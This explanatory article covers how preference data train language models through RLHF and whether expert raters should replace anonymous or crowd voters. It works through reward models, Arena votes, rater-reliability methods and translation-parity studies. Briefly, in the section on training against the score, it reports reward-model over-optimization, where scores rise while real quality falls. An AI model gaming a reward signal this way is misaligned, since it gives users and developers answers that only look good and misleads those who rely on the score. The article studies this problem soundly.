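# Why expert preference data may replace random users' preferences in training language models

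## How comparisons between answers train a language model

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these records for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people will probably prefer. The people whose judgments are recorded are called raters. They include paid contractors, customers who click a thumbs-up button, and anonymous visitors to a public voting website.

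When developers first trained general-purpose assistants on people's comparisons between answers, around 2022, the models made mistakes that most adults could spot. Models now answer questions in medicine, law and mathematics that most raters could not answer themselves. Some researchers and companies argue that votes from such raters are becoming less informative and that expert judgments should replace them. Whether they are right depends partly on how votes change a model's behavior and partly on who votes.

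### Why raters choose instead of write

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers can fix part of this by paying people to write good answers and training the model to imitate those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI began this way with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

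Writing answers is slow, though, and a model that only imitates has trouble surpassing the people it imitates. People can tell a good answer from a bad one long before they can write a good one, which Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as one of the core reasons preference data works. For example, a reader who can't write a decent sonnet can still pick the better of two. Some early evidence suggests that choices can take a model past human writers, at least in raters' eyes. The AI company Anthropic hired professional writers to compose replies and asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to compare them with its own model's. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57% of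 the time, but they warn against reading much into the figure.

Asking raters which of two answers is better also avoids the need for a shared scale. Two raters may think equally well of an answer, yet one gives it seven out of ten and the other gives it five, and a developer cannot easily make thousands of raters score consistently.

The drawback of comparisons is that they only rank answers relative to each other. If both answers are wrong, the winner is only the less wrong one. A model can still learn from such a pair, as Lambert points out, but the record doesn't show whether the winning answer was correct.

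### From a choice to a score

The developer has the model generate two answers to the same prompt, which can differ because generation involves some chance. A rater reads both and picks one. OpenAI sped this up by asking its contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so about 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons than prompts.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. OpenAI built its reward model from a language model by swapping the last layer, which normally chooses a word, for one that outputs a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If the reward model scores answer A at *a* and answer B at *b*, then the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

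P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Take scores of 2 and 1. Exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the chance is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A high score therefore means nothing on its own. It means only that raters would probably pick this answer over a lower-scoring one.

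Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions better match the recorded choices. For each comparison, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Training then changes the reward model to reduce the penalty. A vote for A widens the gap between the scores slightly, and a vote for B narrows it by about 2.7 times as much because the model gave B a lower probability. If 73 of every 100 raters choose A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1. If raters split evenly, the gap shrinks to zero, even when A is right and B is wrong.

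A developer rarely has 100 votes on one pair. For most of OpenAI's comparisons, only one contractor judged the pair, so the reward model has to generalize from similar pairs. It can do this fairly well. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predictions with new choices by raters and found that the models trained only on helpfulness judgments were very well calibrated. When these models predicted a 73% preference for an answer, raters chose it about 73% of the time.

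The formula has no term for the rater, so a pharmacist's vote on a question about drug interactions counts the same as a guess. An unconditioned vote is one counted without regard to who cast it or what that person knows. The reward model pools all these votes into one score.

### Training against the score

In the last step, the reward model replaces the rater. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT for 256,000 rounds this way, using about 31,000 prompts and no new human judgments.

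Pushed too far, this goes wrong. Over-optimization is training against a reward model so hard that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. OpenAI's defense was to subtract a penalty from the score. For each answer, the main part of what the training maximized was

score − 0.02 × log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability that the language model now gives to that answer and *q* is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. An answer that has become far more likely than it used to be loses some of its reward, which keeps the model close to where it started. Bai and colleagues could watch the problem begin. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and then trained a language model against one of them. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model in use gave higher scores than the one held back,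 so some of the apparent improvement was no longer real.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on a blog. The model measures whether an answer looks good to people, which is different from whether it solves the problem correctly.

Still, the method worked very well by its developers' own test. Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and contractors who had supplied no training data did so at about the same rate. All of these contractors judged the answers by reading them, so the result mainly shows that RLHF produces answers that readers like more. On a separate test of truthfulness,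 InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

Developers have since modified this method. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. AI feedback replaces the human rater with another language model, though Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is not public. Verifiable rewards replace the reward model's score with an automatic check, such as whether software passes a test or a final answer in mathematics is correct. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check.

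The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, whoever judges them, because models write differently and a reward model is most reliable on the kind of answer it was trained on. For this reason, Anthropic retrained its models roughly once a week for about five weeks and showed each new version to its raters. Preference data becomes less useful as the model changes, so a company that switches to expensive raters has to keep paying them.

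### Who makes the choices

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. It favored those whose flagging and ranking agreed with its researchers' at least about 75% of the time. This tested care and agreement with the researchers, not knowledge of any subject. OpenAI also generally told contractors to skip prompts that called for expertise they lacked, which presumably left less data on the questions where expertise matters most.

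Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, but none had a doctorate. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time, compared with about half the time for people choosing at random. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, and reversed that order for the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues reported all this and did not claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

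Anthropic vetted crowdworkers more lightly for its 2022 dataset. It invited US workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and added freelancers from Upwork. Roughly 20 prolific Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the early data. Staff read samples of workers' conversations and kept the workers who wrote well, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. They did not filter workers by how well they chose between answers. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

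On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. (OpenAI's 73% figure is for agreement among contractors, so the two are not strictly comparable.) The written instructions warned workers never to reward a falsehood, but the team did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere, an easy error to catch. The usual quality checks also failed, partly because choosing became harder as conversations became more sophisticated. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so they could look careless.

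The reward model still learned a good deal from the data. On a separate set of comparisons testing for helpful, honest and harmless answers, it picked the intended answer 86% of the time, while humans in another group's study averaged 75% on the same set. A model trained on many noisy votes can be more accurate than a typical voter, provided the voters' errors are not all in the same direction.

Once a chatbot is popular, its owner can collect reactions from its users. The simplest interface is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Another shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, as ChatGPT has sometimes done. Nobody recruits or screens these raters, and a click doesn't show what they know or whether they read to the end. Their one advantage over contractors is that they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. Lambert writes that some companies train on these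 reactions while others use them only to compare versions of a model, and that the two-answer test can be very noisy when the answers are nearly identical.

The best-documented source of public votes is Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can then vote for one, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until a winner emerges. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count toward the ranking. Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, giving a score to each model rather than to each answer. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to enter the ranking.

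In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024 and expected most of the voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers. When the platform took the name Arena in January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Arena presents this openness as a strength in its *FAQ*, which says good evaluation reflects real-world diversity and lived experience, "not just expert opinion".

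Arena's main product is a ranking, but model developers also use its users' votes in training. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its users' feedback with developers, and LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how laboratories train models. Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million within roughly eight months of its first paid evaluation service, according to Lambert's lecture.

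To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues had experts rejudge 160 randomly chosen contests in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models. The experts agreed with the original voters between 73% and 83% of the time, and with each other between 79% and 90% of the time. The researchers attributed the difference mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is a respectable result for unpaid strangers, but the models were from 2023, and GPT-4-Turbo was clearly the stronger side, which makes the choice easier. The experts were also Berkeley graduate students who spent three to five minutes on each pair and could use a search engine, so their edge may have come from effort as much as from knowledge.

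In November 2025, Arena launched a ranking that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 5 points on the general ranking but led it by 105 on the expert one. The expert ranking changes both the questions and the voters, so it is unclear from these scores which change caused the difference.

The random-user signal consists of product users' clicks and Arena visitors' votes, which are reactions from whoever happens to use a product or website.

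Developers also buy judgments from people with particular training, usually through data vendors. This is slower and more expensive than collecting votes on Arena, where people vote in return for free access to models. According to Lambert, a smaller contract for preference data of any kind might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away. Lambert also says buyers have to book work in high-demand fields, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead.

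Outsiders know little about how vendors choose the people who compare answers, or how well those people judge, because very few developers publish both their human preference data and how they collected it. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 head-to-head comparisons on Scale AI's own voting platform and found that a person's profession, and not just the topic, strongly shapes which models they like. But this difference in preferences doesn't show that experts judge answers more accurately, which the case for using them depends on.

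### The argument for experts

An expert, for this purpose, is a rater who judges answers to a given kind of task more accurately than most people, whether the proof is a credential or a test. The definition is tied to the task: a cardiologist is a lay rater of tax advice. A modest version of the argument would have expert judgments join the votes already in use. The stronger version has them take over:

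1. A reward model learns the differences between answers that its raters can distinguish.
2. As language models improve, typical raters can distinguish less and less of what separates a better answer from a worse one.
3. What remains in their votes, such as a liking for a confident tone or an agreeable reply, misleads the reward model.
4. Experts can still distinguish better answers from worse ones.
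5. Therefore preference data from experts should replace preference data from typical raters.

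## What a reward model learns when it does not know who is voting

The score *r*(*x*, *y*) that a reward model gives to an answer *y* to a prompt *x* does not depend on who voted. This suggests an exact test. The votes are unconditioned if we can shuffle the raters' names across the records, train again, and get the same reward model.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain prompts, answers and choices, and often timestamps, but do not reliably identify the rater. Developers who use public data therefore often cannot shuffle raters' names, because they don't have them.

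Some invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose that 80% of the people voting on a pair of medical answers are lay raters, and 60% of them choose answer A, which reads well but is wrong. The other 20% are experts, and 90% of them choose answer B. A's share of the whole vote is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

Because the votes split evenly, training pulls the two scores together, and the reward model learns nothing from a pair on which nearly all the experts agree. If the model had been trained on the experts' votes alone, it would have scored B 2.2 points higher than A. If 70% of the lay raters had preferred A, A would have won 58% of the vote, and training would have favored the wrong answer.

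The reward model learns the wrong order because the lay raters lean the same way. If they had guessed at random, B would have won 58% of the votes, and the reward model would have learned the right order, though with a gap of only 0.32 points.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They proved that ordinary preference learning combines these hidden differences by a rule equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that, in their version, scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair compared equally often.

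The Borda count picks the majority's favorite when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins the Borda count, even though most raters rank A first.

| Answer | Share of votes against each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
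| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A beats both rivals head to head, yet B gets the highest score. Without C, which everyone ranks below B, A would have won, so the score depends on which other answers are in the data as well as on who votes. Including C happens to help the experts if they are the 40%, but hurts them if they are in the other group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Dai and Fleisig, notes that the analogy with elections is imperfect because a language model chooses among a vast number of possible answers and changes as developers collect data.

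A vote also records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns from their votes to mention the grant less, which seriously harms the few who need it. The same could happen with expertise, because a doctor who notices a dangerous dose in an answer has one vote, and so does a reader who slightly prefers that answer's tone. The researchers proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always identify which answer is better on average.

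They also found conditions under which pooling does no harm. If the differences between raters are just random noise that affects every answer alike, the reward model generally ranks answers by their average value.

In an experiment on real data, researchers used Anthropic's early dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets of votes, with no record of which instruction applied, preferred the harmful answer on 25% of jailbreaks, prompts that people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes did so on 4%, but it was useless for judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained a model to output a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The better of two versions cut the rate from 25% to 13% with little loss of accuracy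 on helpfulness. The method needs no information about raters, which makes it attractive for old datasets. However, a wide range indicates only that people disagree, so the method can't establish that the experts are the ones to believe.

### Careless votes on Arena

Raters who click without reading add nearly random noise. If 73% of attentive raters prefer one answer to another and a tenth of all votes are coin flips, the recorded share falls to about 71%. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1 to 0.88, but the preferred answer still scores higher.

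Random votes change rankings more easily when the models are nearly tied. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of 55,000 public Arena votes, covering 64 models, with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they followed rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. With 1%, only one of the three moved, by two places. Together, the three models appeared in less than a tenth of the votes, so their ranks were based on relatively little data. Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes is careless, and the researchers say they had no way to estimate it.

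*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports a more extreme result. Deleting two votes, 0.003% of the total, moved one version of GPT-4 above another into first place. The version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model in both votes. These two votes had an unusually large effect, so the result mostly reflects how close the two versions were.

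Careless votes are hard to remove because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit, and the students still agreed very little. A filter that deletes votes for disagreeing with the majority would also delete legitimate differences in taste, and experts' votes on questions most people get wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead comparing a user's overall ranking of models with other people's, which requires many votes from each user.

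### Choosing raters and removing them

A developer who wants better information from votes has four options:

- Select raters before collecting any votes, as OpenAI did when it screened its contractors.
- Filter the data afterwards by deleting some votes or everything from some raters.
- Weight the votes, keeping them all but counting those from more accurate raters more heavily.
- Condition the reward model on the rater by giving it information about who voted, so that it can learn different scores for different kinds of people.

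Selecting experts instead of random users changes who votes, but the reward model is still trained without information about who cast each vote. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) points out that the reliability of feedback depends on both the person and the part of the task being judged. A company that hires doctors, lawyers and programmers and then pools their votes on everything still has much the same problem, because it treats a lawyer's vote on a medical question the same as a doctor's.

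To decide which raters to remove, a company can compare a rater's choices with an expert's or show the rater the same pair twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) favors the repeated pair in many cases, because an expert and a conscientious rater may prefer different answers. The paper models a careless rater as someone who sometimes flips a coin, and a coin flip will match an earlier choice only half the time. Repeating a pair is a good way to test attention, but it doesn't test knowledge well, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass every time.

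Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings express no real preference. In one dataset, the same person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Their evidence on filtering raters comes from PluriHarms, a dataset where 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of various prompts, also out of 100. They compared the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings, and counted a relatively wide spread within themes as inconsistency. They then split the raters at the median inconsistency, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and used a score of 50 as the cutoff for calling the prompt harmful.

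According to the paper, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's label on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the inconsistent half. The abstract presents this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average only about half as far. An appendix reports that 17 prompts changed label when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Labels evidently depend on who votes, but the flips don't show which half was right. The paper's discussion describes removing only the most inconsistent raters, whereas the method in the appendix removes half of all raters.

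A deeper problem with using this measure to find good raters is that a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a person who distinguishes carefully between them will also produce a wide spread. Some experts might look inconsistent for this reason.

The study doesn't test expertise. The PluriHarms raters judged prompts, not answers, and there was no correct rating to measure them against. Education did not predict inconsistency, and the other traits in the data did not predict it well enough to be useful, so a developer probably can't screen for consistency with a questionnaire. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters for consistency would improve a reward model.

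### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Weighting votes by accuracy seems to require knowing the right answers, in which case the votes would be unnecessary. The statisticians Dawid and Skene found a way around this in 1979, when they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, a history that *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. When several people have voted on each of many pairs, the method can run as follows:

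1. Guess the better answer in each pair by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability from how often the rater's votes match these guesses.
3. Recalculate the probable better answer in each pair, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The full method keeps a table for each rater instead of a single accuracy figure. The table gives the chance of each possible vote for each possible truth, so the method can detect habits such as calling too many ties. For step 3, the method multiplies these chances. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A is better, the chance of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. If B is better, it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. With no other reason to favor either answer, the probability that B is better is 0.144 / (0.036 + 0.144), or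 80%, even though B lost the vote two to one.

Estimating each rater's reliability from the votes can help a good deal. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested this with twelve simulated raters, two of them adversarial. With three votes per item, majority voting was right 81% of the time, and the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each rater's error rates, was right 88% of the time. When mediocre raters replaced the two adversarial ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage fell from 7 points to about 3.

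The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if raters make their mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the model's key assumption. If most raters share a misconception, their wrong answers become the first guesses, so the experts who reject those answers look unreliable and lose weight. The next guesses then favor the wrong answers even more strongly. More votes don't help, because the votes are equally consistent with most raters being right and a few usually wrong, or with the reverse, so the method has to assume that most raters are right.

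Language models can share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that, when several got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. On 98% of questions, at least one model was right. People may share errors less often than these models did, but lay raters who all like a confident tone would produce the same pattern.

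*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) used a related method that also infers raters' reliability from patterns of disagreement. In simulations of robots learning to walk and run, it usually beat majority voting, especially when some raters were much more accurate than others. It could also identify a minority that consistently voted differently. The votes alone can't show whether such a minority is expert or consistently wrong, and the method assumes that most raters share the right goal. A developer can find out by including some pairs with known answers and checking who gets them right.

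Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used a version of Dawid–Skene to train language models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them experts. They also gave less weight to contested pairs, and reclassified many as ties and dropped them. On a benchmark of difficult prompts, this raised a Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. A language model, rather than a person, judged which answers won, so these results don't directly show that the answers became more accurate.

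Dawid–Skene is hard to use more widely, partly because it needs several people to vote on the same pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that conventionally only one person votes on each pair. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so usually nobody else sees the same two answers.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, address this problem by checking each vote against the prediction of the language model in training. With MultiPref data, this raised a Llama model's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on a separate benchmark scored by an AI judge. But if a rater who is right 80% of the time picks an answer that the model gives only a 5% chance of being better, the method's formula gives the vote just a 17% chance of being correct. Experts correcting the model's mistakes would often cast such votes, so the method may discount expert votes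 where they are most valuable. Cao and colleagues saw no such failure in their experiments, but acknowledge that it could happen if the starting model were badly misaligned.

### Whether conditioning could rescue random users' votes

Conditioning replaces the score *r*(*x*, *y*) with *r*(*x*, *y*, *z*), where *z* is whatever the developer knows about the rater, such as their occupation or their record on test questions. In the invented medical example, the reward model could learn that lay raters favor A by 0.41 points and experts favor B by 2.2. The developer would then train the language model against the experts' score. Lay votes would no longer cancel expert ones, and the reward model could still learn from them what both groups agree on, such as that an answer should address the question.

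*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset of harm ratings, reports that models tailored to individual raters predicted their judgments significantly better than models of the consensus did. This is evidence that people differ in predictable ways, but not that a developer can use those differences to get more accurate answers.

The main difficulty with anonymous votes is that each person casts so few. Chhan and colleagues mention one method of learning from diverse users that needed 7,500 comparisons per user. Estimating a single reliability score takes far fewer, but Huang and colleagues got unstable scores for raters who had judged only a few pairs. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three votes each, far too few to establish what a typical visitor knows about medicine, let alone about medicine and tax law separately.

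The owner of a product with user accounts is in a better position, because they could ask users about their work, occasionally show them pairs with known answers, and track each user's accuracy by subject. The owner would still need some expert votes to learn what experts prefer, though random users' votes would reduce how many. Those votes are probably worth keeping, since they cost almost nothing to collect. But none of these studies compares a conditioned mixture of lay and expert votes with a smaller, purely expert dataset of the same cost, and a developer would need that comparison to decide how many experts to hire.

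## When raters can no longer tell which answer is better

The argument for using experts depends on the assumption that typical raters are becoming less able to tell which answer is better. This would matter even if raters still did better than chance, because votes lose value quickly as raters get closer to guessing.

Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers with probability *p*, and raters make their mistakes independently. Out of *n* votes, the better answer should get a share of about *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The majority is right if the share ends up above one half. That happens about 95% of the time if *p* is 1.645 standard deviations above one half, so a reliable majority takes roughly

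*n* = 2.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)²

votes, where 2.7 is 1.645 squared. The last column of this table gives the gap that a reward model would learn between the two answers' scores if it had unlimited votes.

| Chance that a rater picks the better answer | Votes for a majority that is right 95% of the time | Gap between scores |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 | 1.10 |
| 60% | 65 | 0.41 |
| 55% | 270 | 0.20 |
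| 51% | 6,800 | 0.04 |

Each time the raters' edge over a coin flip halves, the number of votes roughly quadruples. At exactly 50%, no number is enough. (The formula is slightly off when there are few votes. At 75%, an exact calculation gives nine.)

The formula also implies that one vote from an expert who is right 75% of the time carries roughly as much information as 33 votes from people who are right 55% of the time, or 8 votes from people who are right 60% of the time. If an expert's vote costs ten times as much, the same information is much cheaper to buy from experts than from the 55% raters, but slightly more expensive than from the 60% raters.

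These counts apply to settling a single pair by majority vote. They are not estimates of how much data training needs, because a reward model combines evidence from many prompts. If thousands of pairs compare a clear explanation with a muddled one, even a slight preference for clarity will add up. But pooling evidence helps only with what the pairs have in common. If an answer gets a particular drug interaction wrong, votes on other prompts do very little to help the model detect the error.

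Unlimited votes would not solve the problem in the last column either. If a reward model learns a gap of only 0.04 in favor of the correct answer, it will rank an incorrect answer higher whenever that answer has a feature, such as a confident tone, that adds more than 0.04 to its score.

Raters' accuracy could fall for two reasons. Both answers might become so good that they differ little in quality, in which case experts would struggle too and a wrong choice would do little harm. Or important differences might remain but become harder to see, and only this second possibility supports switching to experts.

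### When more votes make the result worse

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns people voting on two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as more people vote. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 3 people is right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for 11 people and 98% for 101.

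The same mathematics shows that when each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority vote of 101 people is right only 2% of the time, so a developer would do better to ask just one of them.

Independence matters just as much, because raters who read the same two answers can make the same mistake. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on 80% of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the other 20%, where the worse answer repeats a popular misconception. Their average accuracy is 66%, well above chance. But with enough votes, the majority will get nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at about 80%.

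On a misleading pair, a single lay vote has a 30% chance of being right and a majority of nine has a 10% chance, so adding votes makes the error more likely. A reward model trained on these pooled votes would score the misconception 0.85 points above the truth. No number of lay votes can replace an expert's judgment on such pairs.

Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a crowd is good enough. A developer also needs to know whether most raters are wrong on some kinds of questions.

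### The claim that machines had matched human translators

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem years before chatbot developers did. Their experience is relevant because a reward model does much the same job as a translation metric, a program that scores translations. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that both score generated text and that their scores ought to match human judgment. Gehrmann also found that fewer than 10% of citations cross between the two fields, and argues that this separation leads researchers to repeat each other's mistakes.

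Microsoft researchers announced in 2018 that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowdworkers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning, from 0 to 100. The researchers added some deliberately bad translations and excluded anyone who failed to notice them. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, with more than 1,800 ratings for each.

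The crowdworkers gave Google's public translation system only 54.1, so they could easily detect a large difference in quality. But when raters see no difference between two translations, the translations may be equally good, or the raters may be missing something. This is a weakness in the definition of parity, because a machine can reach parity more easily when raters notice less.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, tested whether more knowledgeable raters would notice more. They asked two professional translators and three non-experts to rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The non-experts were bilingual researchers in language technology. All five saw the sentences in their original order, along with the sentence before and the sentence after, and together they supplied 6,675 pairwise judgments. The team converted these to scores with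 TrueSkill, a rating system that, like Bradley–Terry, infers strength from wins and losses. These are the scores for articles originally written in Chinese:

| Translation | Professionals | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

Both the professionals and the non-experts rated Google's translations the worst. Only the professionals preferred the human translation to Microsoft's by a statistically significant margin. The gap between Microsoft and Google was about 1.5 times as large in the professionals' scores as in the non-experts', while the gap between the human and Microsoft was 2.7 times as large. These ratios are rough because the team fitted the two sets of scores separately. Still, the comparison tests the premise almost directly, and it suggests that expertise matters more when the better translation is harder to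 pick out.

The professionals also agreed with each other more than the non-experts did, though agreement was not high in either group. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25 for the professionals and 0.13 for the non-experts.

Five people are a very small sample, and they differed in more than training. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in their command of English.

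The parity claim also had a problem unrelated to who the raters were. Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original text. On those sentences, the raters in the new study found no significant difference between Microsoft's system and the human translator. When Toral and colleagues reanalyzed the crowdworkers' 2018 scores using only text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher, a difference that the easier half of the test had hidden.

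### How much of the difference is expertise

Professionals can miss differences too if they see too little of the text. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked professional translators to choose between the same human and Microsoft translations, shown either as isolated sentences or as whole articles. On isolated sentences, the professionals judged the machine more accurate 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, not a significant difference. On whole articles, the machine's share fell to 37.0% and the human's rose to 52.0%, a significant difference.

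When professionals rated isolated sentences, they reached the same conclusion as the crowdworkers. But some mistakes only show up when sentences are read together. In one article, Microsoft's system called an event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who sees only the second sentence might well miss the mistake, especially without the Chinese original.

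The choice of human translator also mattered. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second professional translation from another company, which had an English speaker polish it. This translation read well but left out more of the meaning, and raters no longer found the human version significantly more accurate than the machine's, even when they saw whole articles.

Only one of the team's five recommendations, to use professional translators, concerns who the raters should be. The others are to show raters whole documents, judge fluency as well as accuracy, avoid human translations that editors have polished too heavily, and test on texts originally written in the source language.

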